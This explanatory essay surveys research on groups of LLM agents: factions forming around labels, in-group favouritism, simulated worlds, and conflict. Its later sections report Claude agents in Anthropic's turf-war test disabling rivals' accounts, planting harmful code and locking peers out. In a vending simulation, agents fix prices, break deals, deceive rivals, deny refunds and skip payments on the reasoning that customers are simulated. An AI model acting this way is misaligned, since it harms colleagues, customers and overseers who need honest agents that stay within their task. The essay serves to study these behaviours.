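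If agents only respond to what they see, testing one agent thoroughly should make it possible to predict a crowd. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tried this with simulated social networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. The researchers asked a single agent the same question 200 times for each possible combination of numbers.

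The predictions closely matched the simulated networks, including the number of initial sharers a post needed to spread widely, but only if they accounted for how many accounts each agent followed. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. Predictions based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared the post, which is 20% in both cases, could be badly wrong, especially in networks where a few agents have very many contacts.

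Repeated exposure also makes an agent more likely to share, because an agent that declines gets another chance each time another contact shares. If it has a 10% chance of sharing each time, the probability that it shares within five exposures is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%.

The success is less surprising given that the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the researchers could measure everything that affected a decision. All the agents ran on one small model, Mistral 7B. It would be much harder to test agents this completely if they worked for days, remembered earlier meetings and read thousands of messages.

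### Selfish strategies that spread

A convention can also spread through the people who choose the agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three inexpensive models to write strategies for collective action games. Half of the prompts told the model to serve the group and half told it to serve itself. The models then turned their strategies into programs, which played in groups of up to 256. The programs could not communicate and received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

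The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher-scoring users. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and the players' total earnings ended up low. Group size matters for the same reason as on the households' private road. In one of the games, a contributor gets back half of what it puts in when the group has four members, but only 3% when it has 64.

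No user in this simulation wants the poor result or expects to cause it. The simulation shows what imitation leads to but not how quickly, and it leaves out reputations, negotiation and punishment, which help people avoid the same outcome.

### Are the models repeating known experiments?

Research on the naming game and similar experiments is probably in the models' training data. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that agents may converge because they recognise the game and know how it is supposed to end. They described the set-up to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is the best move, and many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation itself makes agreement more likely, because its code cuts an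 agent's list of names down to the last one that matched.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that this rule is a standard part of the game and works only within pairs. When they asked the models how many opponents they faced, every answer was "one". A model that followed its own advice would stick to the first letter that worked. Different pairs start with different letters, so the population would never agree. A memorised ending also cannot easily explain why a committed minority can reverse an agreement, or why some populations switch letters on their own.

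The reply is convincing against the idea that agents recite a known result. The agents may still have learned from their training data to repeat what works and switch after a failure, as Flint Ashery and colleagues accept. This possibility matters to researchers who want to use AI agents as stand-ins for people, but it hardly affects predictions of what agents will do, because a habit learned from published research can spread through a population like any other. The objection is also weak against Anthropic's examples of agents acting alike, since no published experiment would lead 18 agents to the name "mvp-game-loop".

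Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on an entirely new game but doubt that this is practical. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, instead gave agents invented records of how labelled groups had behaved. When a record showed an agent's own group favouring outsiders, the agent favoured outsiders too. A model repeating the usual finding about people would have favoured its own group.

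## What makes agents split into factions?

In 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel described experiments in which he sorted people into groups on trivial grounds and asked them to divide rewards between other participants. The subjects knew almost nothing about the recipients except which group each belonged to, and their choices did not affect their own reward. They still tended to give more to members of their own group.

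AI agents often carry labels too. When a company combines models from several developers, each agent may see the others' model names in its instructions or at the top of their messages. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested whether these names affect how the agents work together, even though the names aren't included for that purpose.

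### Games about reaching agreement

Del Giudice and colleagues ran groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents on open models from three, four or five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the largest groups, GLM. They used one model per family, so agents from the same family were copies of each other.

In a game called *Leader Election*, the agents have 20 rounds to elect one of themselves as representative with at least three-quarters of the votes. In *Exclusion*, they vote to remove one another until the number of agents left equals the starting size of the smallest family. Removing an agent takes about two-thirds of the votes. In both games, every agent votes in every round and sends its vote and a short message to two other agents of its choice. The group succeeds or fails as a whole, and no agent earns anything by favouring its own family.

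The researchers varied only what agents could see about one another. Some groups saw only handles such as "agent_3". Others also saw family names, either all true or shuffled so that every agent had a false one. In further runs, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names.

### How to recognise a faction

Del Giudice and colleagues used the votes and messages to build an *agreement graph*, a network that records how often one agent followed another's vote. Suppose agent A sends its vote to agent B in ten rounds, and B casts the same vote in the next round six of those times. The link from A to B then has a strength of 0.6.

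A group counted as factional only if it met two conditions. One was that links between agents with the same label were stronger on average than links between agents with different labels. Pairs that never write to each other count as zero, so same-label links can be stronger on average because agents agree more with those who share their label or because they write to them more often.

The graph also had to divide into communities that matched the labels. An algorithm that doesn't know the labels looks for sets of agents with many agreements among them. A score called *adjusted mutual information* then compares these communities with the labels. For nine agents in three colours, the score is 1 if the communities coincide with the colours and about 0 if the match is no better than chance.

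### Agents followed the labels they saw

Each experiment repeated one combination of game, group and labels 50 times. All 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names produced factions, and none of the 12 without names did:

| What the agents saw | Score in Leader Election | Score in Exclusion | Experiments with factions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 | 0 of 12 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 | 12 of 12 |
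| Shuffled family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 | 12 of 12 |

Shuffling the names is the most informative test because it separates an agent's true model from the model that it and its peers believe it to be. The communities matched the false names and had little to do with the true models. Only two of these 12 experiments also showed factions along true family lines. Both had families of four, three and two agents, and with those sizes, giving every agent a false name means giving all the members of one family the same false name.

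Agents were poor at noticing when they were labeled with the wrong model family. Without a label, they named their own family correctly in 35% of answers. With a false label, they repeated the label in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%.

Groups also split when agents had colours instead of family names, so agents don't need an opinion about Gemma or Qwen to take sides. In Exclusion, the score reached 0.95 with colours, higher than with any family names. Groups with equal-sized families split just as clearly, so one family doesn't have to outnumber the others. Removing Gemma weakened the factions but didn't eliminate them.

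### What the split cost

On average, groups with true labels took 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens to reach a decision. Their success rate was 81%, compared with 96% for groups without labels. The damage varied a great deal with the game and the size of the group:

| Game | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% |
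| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% |

The averages for success leave out the last row, where almost every group failed. In the other five settings, labelled groups used 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens per success.

Labels also hurt performance on questions with a right answer. In a third test, groups elected an agent to answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions for the group. Labels reduced the success rate from 82% to 75% for groups of 9 and from 72% to 64% for groups of 12. A group could fail by electing an agent with the wrong answer or by electing nobody, so labels may have slowed the election without making the agents' reasoning worse.

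### Why would a colour matter?

Agents may split into factions because they favour their own kind, but they could also split without any such preference. The agents need to agree on one candidate and know almost nothing about one another. A label can serve as a focal point, a choice each agent expects the others to make. But when a group has four labels, different agents may settle on different ones. This would explain both why the groups split along the labels and why they took longer to decide.

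One exchange published by Del Giudice and colleagues fits this explanation. An agent running on Qwen but labelled Gemma described the election as a race between a "Qwen-led coalition" and a "unified GPT front", and campaigned for the GPT side. It used the labels to work out which bloc could win, although its own label put it in neither. This is a single case, and other agents may have been more partisan.

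Del Giudice and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to its peers' votes, given what the agent had just read. When labels were visible, models assigned higher probability to votes from agents with their own label, and when names were shuffled, this preference followed the false names. Similar writing style could not explain the preference, because its effect was small and followed the true models rather than the displayed names. However, an agent that mostly hears from peers with its own label may come to expect votes like theirs without favoring those peers.

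Agents in Exclusion may also be trying to avoid removal. The game's instructions refer to removing agents "from the system", and an agent might treat its own removal as a loss, even though Del Giudice and colleagues describe both games as having no stakes because agents get no individual reward. Banding together by label would then be a way to survive, especially since the final group is just large enough to hold the smallest family. That could be why the factions were clearer in Exclusion than in Leader Election.

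### When favouritism has a price

In both games, an agent loses nothing by voting with its own label. Chen tested how much that matters. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, spent ten rounds dividing points between members of the two groups. Each agent then made a series of test decisions. Chen ran about 4,400 of these eight-agent societies on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

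Favouritism here means the points an agent gives to a member of its own group minus the points it gives to an outsider. With ten points to share, favouritism is 10 if the insider gets everything and 0 if both get the same. The agent must give away all ten points in the free version of the task, but can keep as many as it likes in the costly version.

| Model | Effect of the label alone, free | Effect of the label alone, costly | Added by ten rounds together, costly |
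|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a label effect of more than three points in the free version, and in all twelve the effect shrank by about two to seven points in the costly version. The wording also mattered. When Chen deleted a sentence telling the agent that it would receive nothing either way, the share of all-or-nothing splits on GPT-4.1 mini fell from more than half to a quarter.

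When agents had to give something up to favour their own group, shared experience mattered more than the group label. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, ten rounds together raised favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points, and agents extended it to strangers who carried their group's label. The effect was fragile on weaker models, and rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed it on GPT-4.1 mini. It persisted on the nine stronger models under every wording Chen tried.

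Both changes are partly due to how many points agents kept. An agent that keeps six points has only four left to divide, so its favouritism cannot exceed four. Without a shared history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, depending on the model. With one, agents on nearly all the models kept less than three. Letting agents keep points therefore makes the label's effect look weaker, and the history's effect stronger, than if Chen had measured only how agents divided the points they gave away.

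### Agents copy what they see their group do

To find out what agents learn from ten rounds together, Chen replaced the real history with scripts. The table gives favouritism in the costly task:

| What the script showed | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favours its own members | 6.0 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Everyone divides points equally | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
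| The agent's own group favours the other group | −5.0 | −8.0 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
| Each group favours its own, but this insider was stingy to the agent and this outsider generous | 4.3 | −7.7 | −7.5 | −4.0 |

Chen concludes that agents conform to what they have seen their group do and have no fixed preference for the group itself. An individual's record can outweigh the group's. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models rewarded a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest favored the group member.

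Whether GPT-6 Astra took sides depended on how its group started. When its agents built up their own history, they split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. They started out fair, so each agent saw only fair behaviour. But the same model favoured its own group when a script showed its peers favouring theirs. A developer who tests Astra only among copies of itself could conclude that it doesn't take sides, and then see it do so in a mixed group. Opus 5.5 was more resistant, since it copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism.

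Conformity could also have strengthened the factions in the voting games. If a few early votes happened to follow the labels, other agents might have copied the pattern. Del Giudice and colleagues did not test this, and they used only fairly small open models. Since a bare label had almost no effect on Astra, Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5, groups of those models might not split unless something else started the pattern.

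### Agreement, loyalty and hostility

The voting games show that visible labels influence whose votes agents follow within a game of at most 30 rounds. They do not show that agents would stay loyal to a label afterwards or dislike agents with a different one. Chen's other tests address these questions more directly.

Agents on most of the 15 OpenAI models Chen tested seemed loyal to their groups. Chen made some groups much richer than others, then offered agents a free move to another group. No agent accepted on eight of the models, and at most 10% did on six more. But when the richest other group invited them, 93% of agents on GPT-4o left, compared with at most 3% on six stronger models.

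The loyalty was also easy to redirect. After Chen moved agents to a new group, agents on 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one. On some models, agents kept rewarding former companions who had treated them well, which looks more like gratitude to individuals than attachment to a group.

Agents readily turned against their own group when it mistreated them. In one scripted continuation, two members of an agent's group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along. When agents could leave for a neutral third group, 92% to 100% of them on 14 of the 15 models gave up three of their ten points to do so. Those still dividing points mostly kept them and did not reward the other group. The victim's attachment to its group recovered more when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the offenders than when the victim received an apology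 or got its points back.

Chen found little general hostility to outsiders. Mistreatment by the other group made agents favour their own group more on some models and less on others, and agents did not punish members who had left. Grudges against particular agents lasted longer. On the strong models, an agent that had been persecuted still gave its persecutors almost nothing 15 quiet rounds later, even after an apology.

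All of this depended on records in the agent's context. When Chen hid the group labels and gave the candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models. A new instance without those records would have no history on which to base loyalty, though a group label could still influence it.

### When the outsiders are people

If agents favour their own group, they might treat one another as insiders and people as outsiders. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, with 64 agents playing students at one school. In the first condition, the agents formed two groups. In the second, they formed a single group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human.

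An agent divided points by choosing one of 13 columns. In one version of the task, column 7 gave each recipient 12 points, while column 1 gave the first recipient 18 and the second 6. Moving from the middle towards column 1 therefore favoured the first recipient. Two other versions changed how much the second recipient lost for each point the first one gained. When the first recipient was an insider and the second an outsider, the average choices were:

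| Outsider's loss for each point the insider gains | Outsider is an agent | Outsider is a human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 point | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| ½ point | 2.8 | 7.0 |

When both recipients belonged to the agent's own group, the average was about column 7, so agents were biased against other agents but not against humans. In the middle row, an average near column 4 gives the insider about 15 points and the outsider 9. The bias was larger when it hurt the outsider less.

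Wang and colleagues think that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which restrains the bias only while an agent believes it is dealing with people. The bias returned when the researchers tampered with the agents' stored beliefs about who was human.

The result is only partly reassuring, because the agents never dealt with real people and gained nothing from any choice. Having nothing to gain exaggerated the effect of labels in Chen's tests. An agent that is fair to people when dividing other agents' points may not be fair when it has something to gain.

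### Rival camps in an open world

The experiments described so far assigned agents to groups in advance. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world without assigned groups, where agents have more to disagree about. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid. They need food to survive, live for at most 100 time steps, and can reproduce. They can also give energy to neighbours or steal it from them, and leave texts for others to read, change or destroy. The agents used an open model from DeepSeek, and runs lasted up to 3,000 steps.

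Late in one run, the texts gave opposing views on who should be in charge. At step 2603, a text ordered everyone to report to a certain square and threatened those who refused. Between steps 2664 and 2707, several manifestos urged agents to pursue their own goals and called mandates outdated. At step 2790, another text threatened destruction for anyone who collaborated without authorisation.

The exchange spans 187 steps, nearly twice an agent's maximum lifespan, so no agent was present throughout. If these were factions, texts must have helped to sustain them as their members died. But we cannot tell from the texts alone how many agents took each side, or whether anyone obeyed. The researchers had also given agents personality traits, including different degrees of dominance, partly to counteract the models' tendency to cooperate. Some of the commanding tone may therefore come from the experiment's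 design.

*TerraLingua* also uses a program to group agents into communities, but these are not like the factions in the voting games. The program links agents that met, exchanged messages, were related or passed things to one another, even if the contact was hostile. Two agents that kept robbing each other could be in the same community, as could agents whose lives never overlapped.

Open hostility was rare. Claude models labelled the events in each agent's life and found only about 0.12 acts of aggression per agent even in the most aggressive version, where agents could not read the texts that others had left. Aggression was higher with plentiful food than in most versions with scarce food, but the agents with plentiful food also had longer memories, so food may not have been the reason.

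Some of the hostility had nothing to do with groups. One agent tried to deceive all the others by posting a false warning that food was sparse in the south, hoping to have the area to itself.

### When a split reduces overload

Factions made the voting games harder because the agents had to agree. But when agents compete for something scarce, it can be worse if they all do the same thing. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with limited places, such as charging points for electric cars. If too many tried at once, it overloaded. The agents ran on very small models (124 to 410 million parameters) that could fit in a car or a medical device.

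In each round, an agent's model sees how many agents tried recently and predicts the next number. A separate program, which unlike the agent knows how many places there are, turns the prediction into *q*, the probability that there will be room. The agent then tries with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

where *p* is its disposition. An agent with a *p* of 1 follows the forecast and an agent with a *p* of 0 does the opposite. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of room, the follower tries 80% of the time and the contrarian 20%. An agent wins by using the resource when there is room or by staying away when there is not, and it adjusts *p* as it goes along.

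In the most elaborate version, Johnson's program also sorted agents into groups with similar dispositions and let each group influence its members. The agents usually settled into groups of 3, 3 and 1 within about 50 rounds. One small model joined models from a different family rather than its sibling, so disposition mattered more than origin.

Johnson explains the effect of grouping through the variance of demand. If the members of a group always act together, the group's contribution to the variance is proportional to the square of its size. Assuming that the groups act independently of one another, their squares can simply be added:

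| How seven agents divide | Variance measure |
|---|---|
| Seven independent agents | 7 × 1² = 7 |
| Groups of 3, 3 and 1 | 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 |
| Groups of 3 and 4 | 3² + 4² = 25 |
| Groups of 6 and 1 | 6² + 1² = 37 |
| One herd | 7² = 49 |

The split into three groups therefore caps the measure at 19, compared with 49 for a single herd. But 49 is the worst case without groups, not what Johnson measured in the ungrouped agents. The measure also describes how widely demand swings, not how often it exceeds the limit. When there are only two places, a single group of three exceeds the limit.

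In the simulations, grouping reduced overload when places were scarce. Johnson reports a drop of 11.9 percentage points but attributes it to two different populations. In the main text, the drop is for a resource with two places, which in the main experiment means seven agents. In a figure caption, it is for 15 agents with room for 40% of them. The caption is probably right, because Johnson's statistical test for 15 agents matches the reported drop and its margin of error.

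When the resource had room for two-thirds of the 15 agents, grouping increased overload by 8.9 points. Groups increase overload when places are plentiful because they make agents more likely to arrive together. For example, if seven agents share five places, two groups of three overload the resource whenever both try to use it at once.

Under scarcity, agents that each flipped a coin still caused less overload than grouped agents or any others, although Johnson had weighted the coins to match the number of places. With a single place, followers in the grouped version won 84% of the time even though the resource overloaded in 92% of rounds, presumably mostly by staying away while the contrarians crowded in.

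Johnson's program supplied the grouping mechanism, so the experiment shows how factions can affect demand, but not whether agents would form them on their own. Factions that agents form around labels might not have the same benefit. Johnson's groups reacted in opposite ways to similar forecasts, so one tended to hold back when the other went ahead. But two groups labelled with different colours might both want the same charging point at the same time.

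## When do AI agents fight one another?

AI agents fight when one deliberately undoes another's work or takes away its ability to act. Agents that compete for the same charging points can get in one another's way without fighting. Observers can find it hard to tell the difference, as a dispute about Wikipedia's bots showed years before today's agents existed.

### What counts as a fight?

Wikipedia volunteers run bots, small programs that make routine edits such as repairing links. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often these bots *reverted* one another, meaning that one bot restored a page to the version before another's edit. Over ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people about 3 times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years.

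Later in 2017, Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker looked at what the edits did and concluded that the great majority were not conflicts. Suppose an editor renames a page and a bot updates the links to it. If another editor restores the old name, a second bot changes the links back. The second bot has reverted the first, but both did what Wikipedia's editors wanted. Geiger and Halfaker did find some bots that followed incompatible rules, but this was uncommon.

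Even those bots could not escalate, because they were programmed only to edit pages. The worst they could do was repeat the same edits until a person noticed. An agent running on a language model can take many more kinds of action, and it can also guess who is undoing its work.

### Three copies and one server

Anthropic tested what agents do with that freedom. In each run, three instances of one Claude model had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a separate computer, each in a different language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model. The idea for the experiment came from similar behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use.

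Only one agent could achieve its goal, so the agents were bound to undo one another's work. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. A person whose work kept being replaced might instead suspect a mistake, or a colleague with different instructions.

They then protected their own work and sabotaged everyone else's by disabling one another's accounts, writing programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and planting harmful code that seemed to come from another agent. An agent that did this only in self-defence looked just like an attacker to its rivals, so their suspicions became better founded as the fight went on. Political scientists call this a *security dilemma*, and it can lead two countries to arm against each other even if neither wants a war.

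An agent running on Mythos Preview considered using force against the other agents even though it recognised them as colleagues. It worked out that it could take away their access. It called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed the harm against an endless contest that would leave the server unusable.

A run could end in *force*, when one agent locked the others out, or in *passivity*, when all but one gave up. It ended in a *truce* if all three agreed to stop or agreed on a way to decide. Some runs never settled at all. The results differed greatly between models:

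| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens still unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, mostly within two hours |

In many of the truces, agents left one another notes or messages explaining their instructions and apologising. They removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. One agent running Opus 4.8 admitted that it had "behaved badly" while its peers had acted with integrity.

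The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended, and the agents may have behaved badly before then. In some runs with both Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic notes that these models often won by force before settling the conflict productively, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. The figure doesn't show how many truces came after a lockout, which would matter to anyone who depended on the server.

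Anthropic suspects that the models differed in how well they considered what others were trying to do. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider this and kept escalating, using their instructions as justification. With 120 runs per model, the difference between the oldest models and Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance. But every run used the same conflict and three copies of a single Claude model, so the experiment cannot show how agents from different companies would treat one another.

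### Why fight when a deal would be better?

Fighting is wasteful, so in principle some deal should leave both sides better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two rational governments would still go to war when they would suffer the losses themselves. He set aside wars started by irrational leaders, and by leaders who choose war because other people suffer the losses.

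Suppose that A and B both want a prize worth 1. A would win a fight with probability *p*, and fighting would cost them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A can then expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from a fight and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. If *x* is A's share in a deal, both sides prefer the deal whenever

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two costs added together, so some deal always exists if fighting costs anything. Fearon's explanations describe what can go wrong with this reasoning. The table uses a prize of $100 and, except in the last row, a cost of $10 for each side:

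| Situation | A's minimum | B's minimum | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know that A would win 60% of the time | $50 | $30 | Yes, with $20 to spare |
| A expects to win 80% of the time and B expects to win 60% | $70 | $50 | No |
| Whoever strikes first wins 80% of the time | $70 | $70 | No |
| A would win 60% of the time and fighting is free | $60 | $40 | Only on that exact split |

The second row is a problem of *private information*. Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't. Telling each other doesn't solve this, because each would gain by exaggerating.

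The third row is an *inability to commit*. A and B would both do better by splitting the prize equally than by fighting, but each could gain by agreeing to the split and then attacking first. Neither can trust the agreement without somebody to enforce it.

Fearon's last explanation is that the prize may be *indivisible*, like a dog left to two heirs. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because governments can take turns or pay compensation. They could also draw lots. A lottery that gives A a 60% chance is worth $60 to A and $40 to B, which is better for both than the fight in the first row.

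### Which explanation fits the turf war?

The fights clearly started because the agents lacked information, but the problem was simpler than the one Fearon had in mind. At first, the agents had no reason to hide their instructions. They did not know there was anyone to tell, and when something went wrong, they guessed that it was hostility instead of asking.

The agents had private information in Fearon's sense only after they began deceiving one another. One agent, running on Opus 4.6, planned to make its version of the program identify itself as a rival's version. A few tricks like that make an honest explanation harder to believe.

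Agents also vary in how well they notice lies. Anthropic had a listener make ten to fifteen decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The listener wasn't warned that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch contradictions by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. This ability might have helped Mythos 5 in the turf war, although the two experiments tested different things.

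The lockouts are consistent with an inability to commit to a deal. An agent that stops to negotiate risks losing its access during the talks, so it may do better to strike first. But the problem cannot have been insurmountable, because agents kept truces that nothing enforced. Some even gave up a complete victory, which the governments in Fearon's model would never do because each cares only about its own share.

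The agents also could not easily divide what they were fighting over, because each had orders to convert the whole program to its own language. In several runs, agents on Mythos 5 got around this by holding a tournament that the best-performing language would win. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other agents accepted the result.

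The tournament ended the fight, but two of the three agents abandoned their instructions because of a contest that one competitor had biased and no person had agreed to. The agents that asked for human help made the better choice, because only a person could say which of the three instructions was right.

Fearon set aside the explanation that the people who start a war may not suffer its consequences, but it may matter more for AI agents than for governments. An agent doesn't pay for the computing power it uses or suffer when the server goes down. If its only goal is to complete its task, it avoids no losses by making a deal, as in the last row of the table. I would therefore mostly blame the early misunderstanding and the agents' disregard for losses that fell on other people. In its own account, Anthropic similarly blames agents that follow an instruction literally without considering what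 else the user values.

### Would readable code or shared weights help?

Programs can sometimes read one another's code, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this could solve a commitment problem. Suppose each player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it, word for word, and defects otherwise. The other player can then do no better than submit the same program. Both programs then cooperate, and if either player changes its program in order to cheat, the other player's program defects.

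This works because the program is short and its text determines what it will do. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody can translate into a readable rule, and on a context that may change after the inspection. The inspector also needs proof that the program it read is the one running, which is hard to get from an agent that disguises its software. Agents could therefore enforce an agreement by writing it into a simple program that none of them could alter, but they would gain little from reading one another's weights.

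The agents would have needed to read one another's instructions to prevent the original misunderstanding. They had identical weights, from which they could not have learned why the program kept changing.

Agents that share weights tend to behave alike, but whether this helps them avoid fighting depends on how the model is inclined to act. Three copies of Mythos 5 nearly always ended in a truce, while three copies of Opus 4.6 rarely did. An agent that is inclined to strike first and knows it is facing its own copy has good reason to attack quickly, because the copy is probably inclined to do the same.

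Agents can't split an indivisible prize, even if their code is readable or they share weights. These features could still make a lottery easier to accept, since agents could check that the program drawing the lots was fair.

### Rivals in business

Unlike the turf-war agents, agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, are instructed to compete. In the single-player version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with untrustworthy suppliers. In the Arena, according to AI Engineer, several agents each run a machine and can undercut one another or make deals. *Andon Labs*, an online guide to Anthropic's tests, adds that when Mythos Preview took part, agents were threatened in their instructions with shutdown if they did badly.

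Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel, steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold them stock at a markup when they badly needed it. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model also avoided giving customers refunds.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed on a simulated San Francisco street. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch passage that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

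Sol's trick is an example of the commitment problem. If customers always chose the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices were equal, each seller that kept the deal would earn 65 cents on a third of the bottles. A seller that undercut the others by one cent would earn 64 cents on all of them, almost three times as much, until the others responded.

According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. A model that makes more agreements has more to break, so the counts are weak evidence of how trustworthy each model was. Opus 5 dropped one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler without being told to, and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds.

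These agents had a strong incentive to beat their rivals, but they came up with the betrayals and cartels themselves. The same agents colluded and fought within one simulated year.

### When Anthropic left out some training

In Andon Labs' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models but also did worse in business. Anthropic had dropped some business training to make the model more honest, according to *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a review of the model. Anthropic reported substantially less deception and other misconduct than in Opus 4.7.

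In one case, Opus 4.8 declined to fix prices because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often turned down collusion on ethical grounds. This difference matters because an agent that behaves well only out of fear of punishment may stop when it thinks nobody is checking.

Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5, which lied and colluded again. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an action, not on how much harm it would do. Opus 5, which broke 11 agreements, came after Fable 5.

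The comparison can't show whether business training makes agents ruthless, because Opus 4.8 differed from other Claude models in more than one way. To isolate the effect of the training, Anthropic would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether they received it, and put both in the Arena.

The Arena's agents may also have identified it as a simulation in which nobody could get hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that nobody has established whether models distinguish simulations from real business as reliably as people distinguish video games from real life.

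In October 2026, teams of GPT agents played games against teams of Claude agents. The rules required the teams to fight, so the results show how skilfully they fought but are poor evidence of whether agents are inclined to fight.

### Does an outside rival make a group more cooperative?

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed a reason why a common enemy might unite a group. *Parochial altruism* combines generosity towards one's own group with hostility towards others. Each trait is a disadvantage by itself, because generous people give up resources for benefits that selfish neighbours share, and hostile people miss the gains from dealing with outsiders. But groups with many parochial altruists tend to win wars. In Choi and Bowles's simulations of early human groups, winning groups displaced losing ones, so generosity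 and hostility could evolve together although neither would have survived alone.

AI agents have no such ancestry, but they might have picked up the pattern from human writing, or a developer could recreate it by training teams against one another and keeping whatever helped the winners. The theory is therefore a reason to test agents for parochial altruism, but not a strong reason to expect it.

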